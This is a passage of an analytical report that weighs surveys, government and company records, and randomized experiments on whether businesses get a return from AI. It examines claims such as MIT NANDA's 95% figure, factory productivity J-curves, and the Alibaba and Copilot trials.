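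Many of the organisations behind these surveys also sell help with AI. Microsoft's new unit will reach customers partly through PwC, McKinsey has an AI consulting arm called QuantumBlack, and Korst, who once held leadership roles at Microsoft, runs an AI consultancy. This doesn't mean their figures are wrong, but a finding that most companies struggle while a few do very well could help them sell their services.

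The surveys largely agree that companies using AI for growth report better results than those using it only to save money. In the 2026 Wharton survey, 35% of departments that judged AI by growth reported a strong return, compared with 13% of those that judged it by efficiency alone. PwC found that 44% of the companies with both higher revenue and lower costs had built AI into their products and services to a large extent, compared with 17% of the others. This fits Althoff's view that executives should aim for more than efficiency. But the cause may run the other way, since a department whose sales are already rising has good reason to choose growth as its measure.

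### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The project develops technology for networks of AI agents. The figure is the most famous in this debate, and press coverage soon turned it into a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

The NANDA researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They counted a specialised AI tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Only 5% of organisations had a tool that met this definition.

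The report's own figures don't support the claim that 95% of pilots fail. About 60% of organisations had looked into specialised tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had succeeded. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75%. Most of the 95% counted as failures had never piloted a specialised tool. The 95% figure also excludes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which about 40% of organisations had successfully put into use.

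The sample was also small and far from random. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents two or three of them. The definition counts a return that nobody noticed or measured as no return, so a company that saved a lot of money but had no baseline to compare with could easily be classed as a failure. The report recommended agents that remember and learn from their users, which is close to what NANDA was working on.

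NANDA's findings suggest that few organisations could point to a clear gain from a specialised AI system in early 2025. That was probably true, and BCG's much larger survey gave a similar impression a few months later. But NANDA's findings don't show how many pilots were failing by late 2026. NANDA also found that tools organisations developed with outside partners reached full use about twice as often as those they built alone. This result received less press coverage but is more relevant to Microsoft's unit. It is encouraging for forward-deployed engineering, though it comes from the same small sample, and the companies that chose partners may have differed in other ways.

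### Why the figures conflict

The surveys differ in almost every way that could affect the answer:

| Survey | Who answered | Unit | Threshold | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | Firm | Any effect on sales per employee in three years | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 89% saw none |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 US finance executives | Firm | None: average change in productivity in one year | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 1.8% reported, 0.6% implied |
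| PwC | 4,454 chief executives worldwide | Firm | Higher revenue or lower costs in 12 months | Sept–Nov 2025 | 44% had at least one |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels worldwide | Firm | Any contribution to EBIT | May–June 2026 | 37% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Those in the same survey who use AI at work | User | Own productivity improved | May–June 2026 | 80% |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | Leaders at large US companies | Firm's AI investments | Positive ROI, in the leader's opinion | Published Oct 2026 | 80%, of which 28 points "strongly positive" |
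| IBM | 2,000 chief executives | Project | The expected ROI | 2025 | 25% |
| BCG | About 1,250 companies | Firm | Value on a large scale | 2025 | 5% |
| MIT NANDA | 52 organisations and 153 leaders | Organisation, specialised tools only | Marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit | First half of 2025 | 5% |

A single company could give nearly all of these answers truthfully. It might have ten AI projects, three of which meet their targets and together add 1% to its operating profit. Its chief executive could tell IBM that 30% of the projects delivered what he expected, and tell PwC that AI has lowered costs. A manager could tell McKinsey that AI has contributed to EBIT and made her more productive, and a vice-president could tell Wharton that the return is positive. The finance chief, responding to the Bank of England's survey, could see no change in sales per employee that he would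 attribute to AI and answer "no impact". BCG and NANDA would probably not count the company among their 5%.

Survey respondents also have different stakes in the result. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed more than 3,200 leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects. These leaders know those projects best, but they also have more reason to call them a success. Finance chiefs have less to gain from praising AI, but they may not hear about improvements that don't show up in the accounts.

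The timing of the surveys explains less than one might expect. Models improved a great deal between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, but the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting an effect on EBIT hardly changed. In Wharton's survey, the share reporting positive returns rose only from about 75% to 80%, and the mix of respondents had changed. If better models were quickly raising returns, more organisations should have reported at least some effect on profit by mid-2026. The effect may have grown at organisations that already had one, but the share reporting a large effect in McKinsey's survey also stayed at about 6%.

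The figures in the table are opinions about returns, some of them well informed. None of the surveys calculates ROI from a project's full costs and benefits, which makes the figures less useful to a company deciding whether to hire Microsoft's engineers.

### What respondents say is holding them back

In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of companies that hadn't invested in AI by the end of 2025 considered the technology too immature, 36% said their workforce was untrained, 36% had privacy concerns and 33% were uncertain what AI could do. Only 18% said it was too expensive, and 11% cited a lack of data.

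Althoff emphasized poor data more, probably because he was talking about customers that had already started. A company usually discovers how bad its data is when it tries to connect a model to it.

At large companies that already use AI, the complaints are mostly about skills and hiring. Nearly half of the organisations in the 2025 Wharton survey reported gaps in technical skills, and 49% of respondents called recruiting people with advanced AI skills a top challenge. Yet investment in training had fallen since the year before. In 2026, 78% of leaders told Wharton and GBK Collective that employees were getting enough training, so those leaders are unlikely to pay for more. Only 56% of junior and mid-level employees agreed that the training was enough.

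One in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. These organisations have already found uses for AI and are now restricting them because of the expense.

McKinsey's researchers put more weight on how companies organise their work. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported large gains said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This is the best support in any of the surveys for what Althoff's unit proposes to do. However, only 92 respondents reported large gains, and each respondent judged both the gains and the redesign, so someone enthusiastic about AI might exaggerate both.

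Embedded engineers could supply skills that companies find hard to hire and help managers redesign a process. They can do much less to train a workforce of 50,000 people. A company that thinks the models are too immature may do better to wait for new ones than to pay engineers to work around the faults.

Some customers may also want less outside help than Althoff assumes. Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, writes that many leaders used to think moving quickly meant finding the right external partner, and now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. Such a company might still hire forward-deployed engineers for its first difficult project, but it would want them to teach its staff to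 do the next one themselves.

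## What company and government records show

Accounts, payrolls and tax records capture changes that executives cannot report because nobody has noticed them. Economists have begun to link these records to data on which businesses use AI. They found losses at first and modest growth later in American factories, and no effect on pay or hours in Danish workplaces. But good records take years to become available, and most of these end before companies had agents in daily use, so they are better evidence of how businesses adapt to a new technology than of what the models of late 2026 are worth.

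### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the official figures, shows that the share using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It was 25.0% in the survey period ending on 1 November.

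*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces two changes to the question in that time. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", then about AI in any business function. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the measured rate climbed from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% under the broader question. The second change seems to have had little effect, since the rate barely moved.

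Canada's statistics agency still uses the narrower definition, which counts AI used in producing goods or delivering services. By that measure, the share of businesses using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026).

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged the six American surveys up to early October and found rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. Rates vary even more by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates ranging from around 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector, with finance and insurance at 33.9%.

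These rates are far below the 78% of American firms that Yotzov and colleagues counted as users from executives' answers, partly because the official rate counts a corner shop and a national bank as one business each. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering last November to January, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of the workforce. Surveying individuals gives a higher figure still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, some presumably without their employer's knowledge.

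The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also gives a figure well above the Census Bureau's, stating that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product by September. The data apparently come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company. These customers probably buy more software than the average business, so the Census Bureau's rate is the better guide to the whole economy.

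In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms using AI had it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Businesses have become better at predicting whether they will use AI than what they will get from it. Late in 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to a July paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported by the trade publication TechInformed. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

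### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve is a pattern in which measured productivity falls after a business adopts a new technology, then rises above its old level. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described it in 2021 for technologies with broad uses, and it has become the standard explanation for why AI spending might be slow to produce returns.

To use the technology, a company has to clean up its data, rewrite procedures, train staff and perhaps run the old system alongside the new one for a while. Accountants record nearly all of this work as an expense in the year it happens. If an insurer buys a $1 million machine, it records an asset and spreads the cost over the machine's working life, but if it spends $1 million of its employees' time redesigning how they handle claims, it records that money as wages for the year, even if the new procedure lasts ten years.

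Meanwhile the company produces less, because some employees are working on the redesign and the rest are learning the new procedure. Productivity is output divided by inputs, so it falls. If the redesign works, output rises later, and productivity then looks better than it really is because the new procedure isn't counted as an input.

A hypothetical company with 100 employees normally adds $10 million of value a year. It puts ten of them on a reorganisation, and value added drops to $9.2 million. Value added returns to $10 million the next year and is $10.6 million from the third year on. Measured productivity goes from 8% below its old level to 6% above it. The company is still $200,000 behind after three years and comes out ahead during the fourth. A researcher with only two years of data would find a loss and a return to normal.

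For the first two years, a failing project looks the same as one that will later produce gains. A supplier can call any early loss the bottom of a J-curve, and the customer can't disprove it until the gains are due. Because an early loss on its own is no evidence that a gain will follow, researchers have to track the same businesses long enough to see whether one does.

The fall in productivity is partly a measurement error if the company has been building a useful procedure that its accounts leave out. But if production lines stop because the new system doesn't fit, the loss is real and the company has to earn it back.

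### American factories before ChatGPT

The best evidence of both halves of the curve comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used two sets of Census Bureau data. The first was a mandatory survey of plant managers for 2021, which they linked to production figures for about 28,500 plants. The second covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms. They compared these firms' results in 2012 and 2017, then followed them to 2021.

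The AI studied predated today's language models. It included cameras that spot defects, software that predicts machine breakdowns, and vehicles that steer themselves around a factory. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021. The researchers scored each plant or firm on how much AI it used and measured effects per standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary around the average.

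Plants that used more AI produced more value, but they were also larger and in different industries, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for those differences. After they also accounted for management, skills, equipment and other technology, each standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and other inputs combined.

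McElheran and colleagues found a similar result when they compared each firm with its own earlier results, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as a good location. Between 2012 and 2017, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity and 2.6% in sales. They had to assume that no firm used AI in 2012, which is nearly true.

Their third estimate, a productivity loss of 44%, needs careful interpretation. The researchers worried that well-run plants might be more likely to choose AI, which would hide some of the damage. So they looked for something that made a plant more likely to use AI without otherwise affecting its productivity, and chose whether its manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name this obstacle used about 0.08 standard deviations more AI, and their value added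 was about 6% lower after adjusting for number of workers and other characteristics. If AI is the only reason for the gap, a full standard deviation more AI would have an effect about twelve times as large. The same calculation for total factor productivity gives the 44% loss.

The multiplication also magnifies errors. If managers who see no lack of AI expertise differ in some other way that lowers productivity by even 1%, the estimated loss would grow by about 12 percentage points. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks and found no sign of such a difference, including in workshops making one-off products, where a perceived lack of expertise had no bearing on AI use. Even so, they apply the 44% only to plants on the margin of adopting, about 3% of the sample. The 1.3% and 2% figures are better guides to what happened at a typical adopter.

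The curve did turn up among firms that were still operating in 2021. For these firms, one standard deviation more AI in 2017 was associated with extra four-year growth of 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in revenue per worker. The measures differ a little, but on these averages the survivors had recovered less than a fifth of the productivity they had lost. The firms that AI hurt most may have closed and dropped out of the figures, and the researchers accept that this probably makes their estimates of the later gains too high. They could not find the point at which adopters came out ahead. The records support a dip and the start of a recovery, but they don't show the average firm rising above its old level.

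### Why older firms lost more

Averages hide the most useful result, which is that the loss depended on a firm's age. The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply roughly this, for one standard deviation of AI use:

Effect on productivity ≈ 7.9% − 3.1% × ln(age of the firm in years)

A ten-year-old firm gains a little under 1%, and the effect reaches zero at about 13 years. A 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the data, loses 2%, and a 50-year-old firm loses about 4%.

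McElheran and colleagues think older factories had more to lose because many had spent decades building up routines in the style of Lean, the method for cutting waste that Althoff recommends. Line workers reviewed performance figures, knew the production targets and reported problems. In plants at least 25 years old, AI led managers to drop some of these practices, especially having ordinary workers review the figures and keeping them aware of targets. The researchers calculate that this accounts for about half of the productivity loss at older plants. The exact share is doubtful because the calculation uses the same method as the 44% estimate, but the result fits the simpler finding about age.

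They also found more half-finished goods on the factory floor, more spending on robots and fewer workers, which suggests that much of the loss was real disruption and not just a gap in the accounts. Plants that used no AI seemed to benefit when other plants in the same firm used it, so the loss at a plant that uses AI can overstate the loss to the firm as a whole.

Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets had smaller losses than others, but firms that competed on price did not. Surveys had suggested that companies using AI for growth get better results. The same pattern appears here in production records, where it can't come from executives giving overly optimistic survey answers.

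It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A company can give its staff a chatbot in an afternoon without moving any machines, and staff who dislike it can stop using it, so the dip should be much shallower. Rebuilding a claims department around AI agents is closer to what the factories did, because it changes who checks what, and the people who leave may take useful habits with them.

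### A 428-point fall at banks

One study, Kikuchi's *The Innovation Tax* (2026), does claim to have found the dip for generative AI. It reported that American banks' return on equity (net profit divided by shareholders' capital) fell by 4.28 percentage points after they adopted the technology. The average return in the data was 10.8%, so a fall of that size would cut a typical bank's profit by about 40%.

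Kikuchi searched banks' regulatory filings for words such as "generative AI", "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", and counted a bank as an adopter from the first 2023 quarter in which one appeared. Kikuchi then compared the adopters with a weighted average of banks that never used the words, choosing the weights so that the average followed the same trend as the adopters before 2023. The estimated effect is the difference that emerged afterwards. This method, called synthetic difference-in-differences, is respectable when the data are good.

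The study covers 809 institutions, but this estimate is based on only 10 adopters and 36 comparison banks. The estimated loss is 517 points for the six smaller adopters and 129 points for the four larger ones. A bad year at one or two banks could change any of these estimates substantially.

Mentions of AI in filings are also a poor measure of whether a bank uses it. The search terms included "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", and a filing could mention a chatbot only to warn shareholders about it. Kikuchi writes that stricter definitions gave similar results, but a bank that used AI without mentioning it in its filings would still count as a non-adopter.

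The timing is a bigger problem. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and interest rates had been rising fast. Both affected some banks' profits much more than others', for reasons unrelated to AI.

The implied cost is hard to believe as well. Kikuchi estimates that profit fell by 0.46% of assets. For the median-sized bank in the data, with $5.8 billion of assets, that is about $27 million a year out of roughly $64 million in profit. Few banks of that size can have spent close to that much on generative AI in 2023, when most were still deciding whether to allow it.

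Other results in the paper suggest the opposite. A second model, which compares banks across the industry, links AI to a return on equity 42 points higher. Kikuchi's quarterly results also show returns falling before adoption and improving afterward. Kikuchi attributes the earlier fall to the cost of preparing. But the method requires returns at adopters and the comparison group to move together before adoption, and the paper itself treats a difference in that period as a warning sign. The 428 points are therefore not a credible estimate of AI's effect on banks' returns, and they provide almost no evidence for a J-curve.

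### Pay, hours and jobs

Denmark has much better records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They chose 11 occupations where they expected chatbots to matter early, including accountants, software developers, teachers and customer support staff. Then they compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT came out.

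After two years, chatbots had no effect on workers' earnings or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who believed they had become much more productive. Wage bills and staff numbers also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, even when employers paid for the tools and training.

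In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided company chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 19% said they were saving more than an hour a day. New tasks had also appeared, such as checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other work.

By the end of 2024, chatbots hadn't made Danish payrolls smaller, so any return for employers had to come from more or better output. The researchers couldn't check whether output had improved, because they had firms' accounts only up to 2022. They see the pattern as consistent with the bottom of a J-curve, when firms have invested heavily but have no hard results yet. The same pattern would appear if the other work people did with their extra time wasn't worth much.

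Some evidence from South Korea supports this second explanation. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, used a representative survey of workers for the Bank of Korea and found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, and mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Korean workers may differ from Danish ones, or Danes may be reluctant to report resting at work in a government survey, and payroll records can't settle which is true.

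American businesses also report few changes in staffing. In a Census Bureau survey last winter, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, according to Tabarrok. The rest were split almost evenly between those reporting more jobs and those reporting fewer. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by Census researchers, found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs and tended to do better commercially. Broad use may have improved their results, or firms that were already doing well may have had more money to spend on AI.

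### Whether later adopters will gain as much

Microsoft's first customers for the new unit are large and well prepared, so good results from them would not show what a less prepared company would get. Agyekum's October 2026 paper discusses this question but does not answer it, though readers could easily think it does.

Agyekum proposes comparing firms by how exposed their payroll was to generative AI before ChatGPT existed:

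Exposure = sum over occupations of (share of payroll × how much of the occupation's work AI could do)

If accountants have a score of 0.6 and drivers 0.1, a firm that pays 60% of its wages to accountants and 40% to drivers has an exposure of 0.40. The researcher then checks whether productivity rose more after 2022 at more exposed firms in the same industry, and whether the extra gain shrinks as exposure rises. The payroll figures date from 2019 to 2021, so a firm can't have a high score merely because it later did well and bought a lot of AI. That possibility complicates most comparisons of adopters with other firms.

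The paper reports diminishing returns in 20,000 simulated firms, but Agyekum had programmed them into the data. The exercise shows that the method can detect diminishing returns. The paper contains no estimate for any real company, as Agyekum says. Agyekum plans to apply the method to Statistics Canada's confidential business records next.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that it isn't consistently higher at those that adopted AI more deeply. The comparison can't show whether the gains have yet to reach revenue or whether, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff were keener to try AI. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure, since a company can raise it by outsourcing work such as cleaning.

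### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September.

This is a company record and not an opinion, but it is a record of output. Writing code is only part of delivering software. Suppose it used to take 30% of the time needed to finish a feature, with the other 70% going on deciding what to build, testing and release. If AI makes the writing 45 times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job takes about 71% of the time it did before:

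0.70 + (0.30 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.71

So the company finishes features about 1.4 times as fast. To approach 45 times, it would also have to speed up everything else. A large rise in code volume can also come from longer programs for the same purpose, experiments nobody keeps, or internal tools.

As with the extra pull requests on GitHub, the return depends on what the additional software earns after the cost of producing and maintaining it. Anthropic's total revenue wouldn't show that return, because revenue also depends on how many customers want its models. The company also uses its own models at cost, while an insurer or a retailer pays the market price.

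Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case. It is young, its staff understand the tool better than almost anyone, and computers can test much of their work. An ordinary business might have one of these advantages but rarely has all three.

### Does organisational change set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the capability of the models. If so, Microsoft's engineers are working on the right problem, and customers will gain little by waiting for a better model.

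The factory records fit the argument well. Firms using similar technology got results that differed in size and even direction, depending on their age, strategy and routines. In Denmark, the share of workers using chatbots almost doubled where the employer made an effort. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of listed companies, finds that early adopters had already invested more in their organisation and other intangible assets. This partly supports Kapoor and his co-authors, although it shows which companies started first, not which gained most.

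But all of these studies compare businesses that had access to much the same technology at the same time. Because the technology's capability hardly varies, organisation will nearly always look decisive. To weigh the effects of the two, a researcher would have to follow similar companies through a big improvement in the models and see whether those that had not reorganised suddenly did better. McKinsey's survey comes closest, since the share of respondents seeing an effect on profit stayed flat through a year of rapid progress, but it too relies on opinion. The company records mostly end too early to test whether better models alone improve results.

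Capability and organisation also affect each other. A company whose agents can work with badly kept files doesn't have to spend months cleaning them up, and it doesn't need a new team of reviewers if the agents can reliably check their own work. Better models could therefore shorten the reorganisation, and the pace would then depend on capability after all, though less directly. Kapoor and his co-authors see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so this may happen in software long before it happens in a sales department.

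Their claim is therefore a good account of the years up to about 2024 and a reasonable guess about the next few. But reorganising is slow, and in the older factories it destroyed routines that had been working. This is a concern for Microsoft's customers, including Unilever, Land O'Lakes and Novo Nordisk, which are each about a century old. Before the engineers replace a weekly meeting or a paper checklist at a company like that, they would do well to find out what problems it has helped people catch.

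## What controlled experiments show

Company and government records cover businesses that chose whether to use AI, so researchers have to ask how those businesses would have done without it. In controlled experiments, researchers randomly assign who gets the tool. These experiments have found that AI speeds up particular tasks, though the gains can be small when averaged over a whole job. One experiment with startups found much larger gains when founders learned where in the business to use AI, but those firms were tiny and were not sent engineers to help them.

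### What random assignment adds

If a bank gives an AI assistant only to the branches that ask for one, any improvement may be due to keener managers rather than the assistant. If the bank chooses the branches at random, those with and without the assistant will have about the same share of keen managers. With enough branches, a large difference between the two groups is then very likely to come from the assistant.

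Some people who are given a tool won't use it, and comparing users with non-users would bring the original problem back. Researchers therefore start by comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, which gives the effect of access. They can then estimate the effect of use:

Effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use caused by access

If access to a tool shortens chats by 1% on average and people use it in a quarter of them, using it shortens a chat by about 4%. This assumes that access makes no difference when people don't use the tool. The effect of access matters most to a company buying licences for all its staff, because it pays for the unused licences too.

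Early experiments on single tasks showed large gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists two results from programming. Developers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster in one experiment and produced 26% more in a set of field experiments. These tools answered questions or completed code as the developer typed, but they were not agents that could take over a whole job.

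### Faster chats at Alibaba

For four weeks in January and February 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer service workers and withheld it from another 3,045. All had been in the job for less than a year. They handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text chat on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, usually with two or three customers at once. The assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, but only in the opening stage of a chat. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

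Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds. Chats lasted nearly eight minutes on average. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at 38%. Workers used the suggestions in about a fifth of chats, but even using them in every chat would have shortened chats by only about 4%.

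Taobao had about 400,000 after-sales chats a day. Shortening each by 5.7 seconds would save about 630 hours of chat a day, or roughly 240 hours of work for people who handle 2.7 chats at once. That is about 30 eight-hour shifts a day, on a platform with some 38,000 service workers.

Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer customers stayed the same. With the assistant, workers reached the standard solution sooner but still had no authority to offer a better one. An engineer who persuaded Alibaba to change its refund rules might have reduced repeat contacts more than one who improved the assistant's suggestions.

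The effects also differed between workers. The researchers divided them into five groups by their customer ratings in the month before the experiment. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest. In the highest group, the share of customers returning within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the best workers divided their time among chats. When these workers used it, they spent more time away from a chat after the opening stage, and about half of their switches were to the opening stage of another chat. Perhaps the assistant made new chats so easy to start that customers in older ones had to wait. The best workers' replies became about 15 to 17% slower in the later stages, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The researchers found no sign that these workers had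 received harder cases or relied too heavily on bad suggestions. The best workers used the assistant about half as often as the lowest group.

The changes in ratings may be exaggerated, however. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so some workers in the top group had probably just had a lucky month, and their ratings would have fallen without AI. Similarly, some in the bottom group had probably been unlucky and would have recovered. Comparing each group with control workers from the same group removes this problem, and Ni and colleagues describe their comparison that way. But their equations for the main analysis adjust for daily changes common to all workers, not for changes within each group. If they used the same adjustment here, they would have counted some changes due to luck as effects of AI.

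The estimate for the lowest group also implies that using the assistant in every chat would raise ratings by 2.1 points, which is hard to believe for a tool that drafts the opening messages. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that some top workers really got worse, because the researchers didn't use repeat contacts to form the groups.

### When an agent runs the chat

In August 2024 Alibaba tested a more ambitious system in an experiment with 647 workers. The 302 in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that ran standard chats by itself, and still handled all other chats themselves. Fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that service became faster and the share of customers returning with the same problem changed little, but ratings of the standard chats fell substantially.

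Workers could take over from the agent when it failed. This preserved quality if the agent couldn't solve the customer's problem, but worked less well if the system escalated the chat because the customer was already upset. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and took less initiative. Earlier takeovers went better. Chats the agent couldn't handle also benefited, because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, quality stayed about the same.

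Alibaba's pay rules may explain part of this. The company paid workers a set amount per chat for standard chats, while pay for the other chats also included a quality bonus, so workers with limited attention had good reason to focus on those. Pay can't explain why takeovers went better for technical problems than for upset customers, since the same rules covered both. Still, a supplier that installs an agent without checking how the customer pays its supervisors could easily get a similar result.

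The pay rules also affect who benefits from the extra speed. When Alibaba pays workers per chat, shorter chats let them earn more per hour but don't directly reduce its wage bill. Alibaba gains mainly if it can run the service with fewer people or keep more customers.

### Copilot in 66 large firms

Microsoft has run an experiment on a product closer to what most of its business customers buy. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms took part in a six-month trial covering 7,137 office workers, half of whom, chosen at random, received Copilot. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked the workers using the records that Microsoft's software keeps of emails, meetings and documents.

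Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and regular use (in at least half of the weeks) cut it by 3.6 hours. Per working day, that is an average of about 15 minutes across everyone given a licence and 43 minutes for regular users, which happens to match the figure Nadella quoted for the NHS. Some of the saving may come from how Microsoft measured email time. Short gaps between emails seem to count as part of a session, so the total can fall when people deal with their email in fewer batches, as Copilot users did.

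Copilot didn't reduce the time people spent in meetings, even though they used it most often there. People with Copilot also completed about the same number of documents. Documents written with colleagues took an average of 12 days, and regular users finished them about three days sooner, but Copilot had no clear effect on documents they wrote alone.

Dillon and colleagues think the difference arises because workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need other people to agree before changing a meeting. Only about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had Copilot. The researchers saw little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which is some evidence against another explanation, that people saved time in meetings and filled it with more discussion. They also found no clear difference between workers who had more colleagues with Copilot and those who had fewer.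 That test was weak, because even in the half with more, only 37% of close colleagues had it.

Workers' firms were the best predictor of how much they used Copilot. At one firm, workers with a licence used it in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. The firm alone accounted for about 26% of the variation in use between workers, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for about 12%. This fits Microsoft's view that employers need help with more than the software. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how each firm managed the rollout, and they couldn't see which firms had trained their staff or changed their working practices.

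The trial didn't measure profit or the value of anyone's work, so it can't show the return on investment. The sample was also unusually favourable to Copilot. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft invited only very large, mainly multinational firms, and those that joined were keen to adopt Copilot early.

### Newer tools, and help in using them

Experiments take so long to publish that many results concern tools few people still use. Programming tools have changed especially fast. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks. Using the coding tool Cursor made them 19% slower, although they thought it had made them 20% more productive. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the tool had limited abilities and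 that developers worked with it step by step instead of handing over whole tasks.

The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because a better model doesn't make people better at judging how long a job would have taken without it. Many executives who say in surveys that AI has made them more productive are making the same kind of judgement.

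*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of more recent tools at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. Developers could use as much AI as they wanted, and human review became a bottleneck. The study had no random assignment, so other changes at the company could have affected the results. The target could also have distorted the measure, since an engineer can raise the number of pull requests by splitting one change into two.

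In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model improved average performance, but some people gained a lot and others gained nothing or did worse. The gains depended on how well people questioned the model and checked its answers, and weren't predicted by their grades or prior knowledge. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the differences. Similar guidance might also help firms that have the same tools but get very different results from them.

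### The mapping problem

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found no clear average effect on business performance. Stronger businesses did about 15% better with it, while weaker ones did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

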